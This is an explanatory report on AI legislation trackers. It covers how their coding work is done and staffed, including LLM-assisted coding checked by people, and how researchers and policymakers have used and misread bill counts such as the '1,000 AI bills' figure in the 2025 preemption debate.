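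Models can also fail to follow a codebook's definitions. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of congressional bills into policy topics. The codebook puts abortion under civil rights, but the models often put it under health, so the researchers added a note about it to the instructions. Most of the improvement came from adding one kind of help, such as definitions or examples, and adding more sometimes reduced accuracy. In a separate task on survey answers, the same instructions could produce different labels on different runs, even at the setting meant to prevent this.

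Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but even a better model can't report a law missing from its sources, and it can still misread a vague category. Anyone who automates coding should test the model on each code against documents that people have coded independently, and repeat the test whenever the model or the instructions change.

Schwab and colleagues used several versions of Claude Opus to propose provisions, and a researcher checked each one. Every AI-assisted record had a confidence flag, and two researchers had to validate any flagged as low confidence. This is a good approach for a small team because people still make every final decision.

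### The people who do the work

Students do much of AGORA's coding. In 2024, Arnold and colleagues thanked 13 undergraduate and graduate researchers, including students at Georgetown and Purdue. The current credits list 20 past and present annotators and four editors.

People also enter this work through short research programmes. Schwab and colleagues did their mapping in a summer 2026 cohort of the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. Five researchers found and coded 101 instruments from 20 jurisdictions in under eight weeks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* has eight authors, three of whom came through MARS, a mentorship programme.

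Research fellows do some of the tracking at the IAPP. At think tanks such as the Future of Privacy Forum, policy analysts maintain trackers and write reports on what the bills would do. At government relations firms, analysts also have to explain what a client could still do about a bill.

All of these jobs require close reading of legal text and consistent use of written definitions, including ones the reader disagrees with. For state bills, knowing legislative procedure matters as much as knowing about AI, since an analyst who doesn't understand carry-over will mark live bills as dead. Basic data skills also help; AGORA's annotators work in Airtable, an online database. In international work, the languages a team reads can limit what it covers. Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions partly by the languages they could read, and they still needed AI-assisted translation for Arabic, German,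 Hebrew and Korean.

A newcomer can practise without a job, because AGORA publishes its codebook and its results. They could code ten documents and compare their answers with AGORA's, which would show fairly quickly whether the work suits them. If they also explained the disagreements, the exercise would make a useful writing sample.

Coding entries can lead to research. Ogadinma Enwereazu, an AGORA annotator, co-wrote the 2024 paper on the archive, and Adrian Thinnyun, one of the archive's editors, worked on the MIT pilot. But the work is repetitive, and someone who wants a career in policy should probably use it to become an expert in one area of law and start publishing analysis early.

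Trackers are funded in different ways. MultiState relies on clients' fees, and the OECD relies partly on officials whom national governments already employ. The IAPP and the Future of Privacy Forum keep some of their tracking for members. The Forum, which invites companies to join, lets anyone use its chatbot tracker but gives only members its full tracking of AI bills. Paying users give a tracker a reason to stay up to date, but they also influence what it covers. Public archives can serve a wider audience, but they need universities or funders to keep paying because the work is never finished.

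Labour has been AGORA's main constraint from the start. In July 2024, annotators had yet to finish 278 documents, far more than they had completed. Georgetown and Purdue already ran the project together, and CSET has since announced that MIT's AI Risk Initiative and Carnegie Mellon University's EncyclopAIdia team are joining. CSET will continue to host the website and data, while its three partners help to find, screen and annotate documents. The stated aims are to cover more documents, add them faster and keep AGORA going as a public resource. The announcement doesn't name a funder.

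More annotators should shorten the backlog, but teams at four universities may come to interpret the same codes differently. AGORA could check for this by repeating its reliability test with each pair at a different university, on more than 21 documents, including some rejected candidates.

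## How policymakers and researchers use trackers, and where the figures mislead

### Finding precedents for a draft

A legislator who wants to regulate chatbots can search a tracker for chatbot laws elsewhere and borrow wording that fits. Officials can also use trackers to follow what neighbouring jurisdictions plan, for example to avoid adopting a conflicting definition. Tracker publishers often describe these uses but offer little evidence that officials do either.

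It is easier to show that legislators copy each other. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared AI bills with two model bills, which are drafts that outside organisations write for legislators to adopt. The report was published by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University. One model bill came from Workday, a maker of human resources software, and the other from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. A handful of bills each year from 2023 to 2025 resembled the Lawyers' Committee draft.

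The matching text doesn't show whether a drafter found the model through a tracker, a lobbyist or a colleague. Colleagues are a likely route, since *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) describes a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states that coordinated the leading bills on algorithmic discrimination.

It is risky to copy a law just because a tracker lists it as enacted. Dean Ball, a longstanding critic of state AI laws, writes in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* that bills based on the same template as Colorado's SB 205 had appeared in nearly 20 states by early 2025. Most of those bills then failed, partly because Colorado was struggling to implement its own law. Anyone who finds a precedent in a tracker should check for later amendments and delays, and ideally call someone in the state that passed it.

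The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit guides officials through this kind of search. An official chooses a country and one of six policy areas, such as data governance, and answers questions about which policies exist. The toolkit then lists the gaps. For each gap, the official can call up examples from the Policy Navigator, starting with countries in the same United Nations regional group. Language models check whether each example fits, and OECD analysts review the doubtful ones. The official can also ask questions about a single document and see each answer next to the page it came from.

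The questionnaire treats "No" and "Don't know" as a single answer, so a gap may mean only that the official hadn't heard of the policy. Regional groups are a rough guide to what a country could copy, since Nepal and Japan are in the same one. Users can switch to a global view.

The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* illustrates the toolkit's intended use with the example of a ministry that has an AI strategy but no oversight mechanism. The ministry finds regional examples and contacts the organisation responsible for one of them. The evidence comes from regional workshops and 14 interviews with government officials and development agency staff, which suggest that officials want a faster way to find examples. This evidence can't show whether the toolkit has changed any policy, and the OECD released the first version without a formal end-to-end test.

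### What researchers have learned from collections of bills

Researchers have used large collections of bills to study which proposals pass. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, analysed 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. They used a two-stage hurdle model, which treats a floor vote and enactment as separate hurdles:

P(enacted) = P(floor vote) × P(enacted, given a floor vote)

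If 30% of bills reached a floor vote and 40% of those became law, for example, 12% of all bills would become law. Separating the stages shows at which stage a factor matters. Khan and colleagues found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while bipartisan support was decisive for enactment. An advocate would therefore need to focus first on the committee and later on winning support from the other party.

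The first finding may partly reflect what the bills contain. If leaders send the most demanding bills to specialist committees, those bills might have stalled in any committee. The abstract doesn't name the source of the bills. MultiState counted almost as many in 2025 alone, so Khan and colleagues must have used a much narrower scope rule or a sample.

They also report that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. *From Proposals to Enactment*, an earlier study of Congress, found that only 4.23% of AI bills reached any final outcome. But Congress often passes AI provisions inside annual defence acts, so bill-level rates can understate its activity.

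Pass rates also differ by subject. Bills on responsible governance were the smallest group Brookings studied, but 44 of the 114 passed (38.6%). The researchers suspect that these bills mostly set up institutions and meet little ideological resistance. Applying one average pass rate to every kind of AI bill would therefore be a mistake.

Pham and colleagues found 1,564 state bills and 240 federal ones from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 in Open States, a project of Plural Policy. They included any bill that contained "artificial intelligence" or a close variant of "automated decision". Other bills had to contain enough related keywords, which excluded an Arizona bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once. They also removed everything from Puerto Rico, whose bills are generally in Spanish, and about 89 budget bills, so the collection can't show how much states spend on AI.

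About 30% of the bills focused on setting up task forces. Bills resembling Workday's model were much less common in 2025 than in 2024, but the 2025 data stop in April, which may explain part of the drop.

Pham and colleagues also tested a method that could help bill drafters. They drew a bill's definitions as a network, with an arrow from each term to the other terms its definition uses. Terms in a loop define one another, which may be harmless or may leave a loophole. They found a loop of three definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress that closely resembles the Lawyers' Committee model.

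### Measuring what documents are about

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores 883 documents from AGORA, all from American public bodies, on five policy goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. It divides each goal into narrower topics, such as testing or whistleblower protection. The software cuts each document into 200-word passages, measures how close each passage is in meaning to each topic, and keeps the highest score.

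These scores measure whether a topic is present, not what the law does about it. A bill that exempts small developers from safety testing could score as highly on testing as a bill that requires it.

The goals also overlap. Carvão and colleagues chose 20 documents as models of safety policy, which averaged 53.3 on safety and 54.7 on national security. The researchers regard the overlap as real because both goals include cybersecurity. But a chart that sorts documents by their highest score could therefore put many safety policies under national security.

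*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* compares 684 federal documents from AGORA with the views of 272 experts. The experts rated how vulnerable each sector is to each of 24 AI risks, from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the sector's share of the documents that mention the risk:

Divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − share of documents

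Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and manipulation, but only 20% of the documents covering that risk mention finance. A rating of 5 and a share of 20% give a divergence of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Finance also had the largest overall divergence. Finance and health care had the two largest divergences when the measure also included how much detail the documents gave.

This doesn't mean finance is under-regulated, because AGORA leaves out general law, and banks and hospitals are already among the most heavily regulated organisations in the country. The study also counts a narrow proposal the same as a major executive order. National security appears in 415 of the 684 documents, though splitting defence acts into separate documents probably inflates that number. The researchers present the gaps as places to investigate further, which is all the data can support.

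### The "1,000 AI bills" argument

Policymakers have also used tracker totals in political arguments. The main example is the 2025 fight over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. On 22 May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Supporters of the moratorium often pointed out that lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year.

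Frazier and Thierer had used the figure two weeks earlier to argue for preemption. The figure amounted to almost eight new bills a day, most of them in the states. They accepted that many would fail, but argued that even a few could do serious damage.

A low count of state laws is weak evidence that states have little influence on AI regulation nationally, because a single large state can affect the whole country. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated developers of the most advanced AI models. Many of those developers are in California, so the bill would effectively have set rules for the whole country. The governor vetoed it. A tracker would have recorded it as one bill from one state.

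Frazier and Thierer also worried about similar laws with different details. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood that May, would have required an annual outside inspection of large AI developers. If a handful of states passed their own versions, a developer might need different auditors applying different standards in each. Courts could also interpret vague terms such as "reasonable care" differently. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily than startups. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, raised a similar concern about a patchwork of state laws even as he signed SB 205.

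In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide for the R Street Institute, a think tank, Frazier and Thierer (2025) write that under the moratorium companies would no longer have to track and comply with up to 50 sets of rules. The cost of tracking is probably the best reason to care about the number of bills as well as the number of laws. In February, a company can't know which bills will pass or how legislators will amend them, so it has to follow many that will fail. This is expensive for a startup without a legal team, even in a year when few of the bills become law.

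But supporters of preemption like many of the 1,000 bills. Frazier and Thierer themselves praise Montana's "right to compute" law and bills to study government use of AI. Pending bills also change. By August, when the RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's decision, Ball described it as having no audit requirement.

### Breaking the figure down

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked in *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills* how many of the bills were near-copies, how demanding they were and how many had passed. Adler then examined the bills and existing analyses, and estimated that about 40% weren't really about AI. Of the rest, about 90% placed no specific requirements on AI developers. About 80% of state bills never become law. Multiplying these shares through gives:

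| Step | Share kept | Bills left |
|---|---|---|
| Bills in the headline figure | – | 1,000 |
| Really about AI | 60% | 600 |
| Specific requirements on AI developers | 10% | 60 |
| Enacted | 20% | 12 |

All three shares are rough estimates. The first two depend on judgements about what counts as "about AI" and as a "specific requirement". The third is the weakest, because it applies a general pass rate to bills that probably face more opposition than most. Using MultiState's 2025 pass rate of 12% would make the final figure about seven. MultiState's own count of 26 laws with private-sector mandates is higher, but it includes duties on deployers.

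Adler prefers an estimate of at most about 40 proposed bills a year that matter for frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced models. This upper limit is a judgement, not a result of the multiplication. It is lower than 60, presumably because many requirements on developers concern ordinary products, such as hiring software. Because it counts proposals, most of which will fail, it is higher than 12.

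Ball, who opposes many state AI laws, reached a similar conclusion. Ball wrote that the figure of 1,000 was accurate but that only "several dozen" of the bills were substantively regulatory. The estimate is more credible because a critic and a defender of state regulation arrived at similar numbers.

Winters and Weiland (2025) used a database from Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab for *Debunking The Deregulators*, a fact check for the Consumer Federation of America. On 11 August 2025, the database held 1,065 state bills, of which 219 had become law. States that Donald Trump won in 2024 had enacted 62% of those laws, contrary to the claim that Democratic states were driving regulation. Winters and Weiland also used the IAPP's tracker, which then listed only 56 bills, six of which had passed. They estimated that AI bills made up just 0.4% of all state bills.

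Some of these claims go too far. Winters and Weiland treat the other 846 bills as failures, but several were still pending in August, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later became law. The share of laws from Republican states doesn't refute the argument about California's reach, and the 0.4% figure doesn't measure what the bills require.

The IAPP's count of 56 bills is also too narrow to measure what critics fear. Ball was more worried about Nevada's and Illinois's laws on AI in mental health than about SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the Illinois law, HB 1806, isn't on the IAPP's chart.

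A PolitiFact article published by Poynter (2025) used the NCSL's data more carefully. Besides the 1,000 bills, it reported that 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted at least 75 measures. It also listed the main subjects of the enacted laws, including health care, government use, crime and elections. The NCSL opposed the moratorium, but the moratorium's supporters used a figure from its data to argue their case.

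The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The number of bills can't have decided many senators' votes, but it was still being cited a week later, when a headline summary in the law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) mentioned more than 1,000 "state AI bills". The article then called them "AI regulatory bills", though many of them were not regulatory.

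In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), refers to "50 different regulatory regimes" and directs the Secretary of Commerce to identify onerous existing laws, but it contains no bill count.

The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does use the figure. It claims that states have introduced over 1,000 AI bills, "creating a patchwork of rules". But bills create rules only if they pass.

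The order also exempts some subjects, including child safety and state governments' own use of AI, from the federal law it asks officials to draft. The University of Florida counted 72 bills on child safety and 223 on public-sector governance in 2025. These are roughly a quarter of the bills in its data, so the fact sheet's total includes many that the proposed law might not affect.

The argument returned in 2026, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 bills as evidence that states were going in 50 directions. The Institute for Family Studies replied with MultiState's figures for 2025, including the 26 laws with private-sector mandates. The reply compared laws from 2025 with bills from a different year, but it did take into account what the laws required.

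### What no count measures

It is hard to tell from a tracker how strict a law is. SB 53 imposes several kinds of duty, but it lets developers write their own safety protocols, and in the version Ball reviewed, no government body had to approve them. HB 1806 contains a short ban on offering therapy without a licensed professional, and Ball couldn't see how a general chatbot could comply when a user asks for help with a low mood. Counting duties could make SB 53 look much more demanding than HB 1806. To compare them, someone has to read who each law covers, what it requires and what the penalties are.

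A law's effect also depends on whether anyone enforces it. The experts Carvão and colleagues interviewed stressed funding and enforcement, and one suggested including enforcement in the score for every policy goal. The December order tells federal agencies to consider making some grants conditional on states agreeing not to enforce certain AI laws while they receive the money. If a state agreed, every tracker could correctly list its law as enacted even though nobody was enforcing it.

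Determining whether laws conflict requires comparing their texts. If all 50 states passed the same disclosure rule, a company might comply with one notice, though it could still face 50 enforcement agencies. Two states with incompatible rules could cause more trouble. Many differences aren't true conflicts, because a company can often satisfy both laws by following the stricter one. Ball found that SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly aligned, and Adler asked critics to name the contradictions instead of implying them by citing the number of bills.

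Trackers also miss practices that nobody writes down. A regulator may privately tell companies how it reads a vague term, or a company may apply California's rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. Companies can also change a product in response to a bill that never passes. Researchers have to interview the companies and officials involved to learn about these practices.
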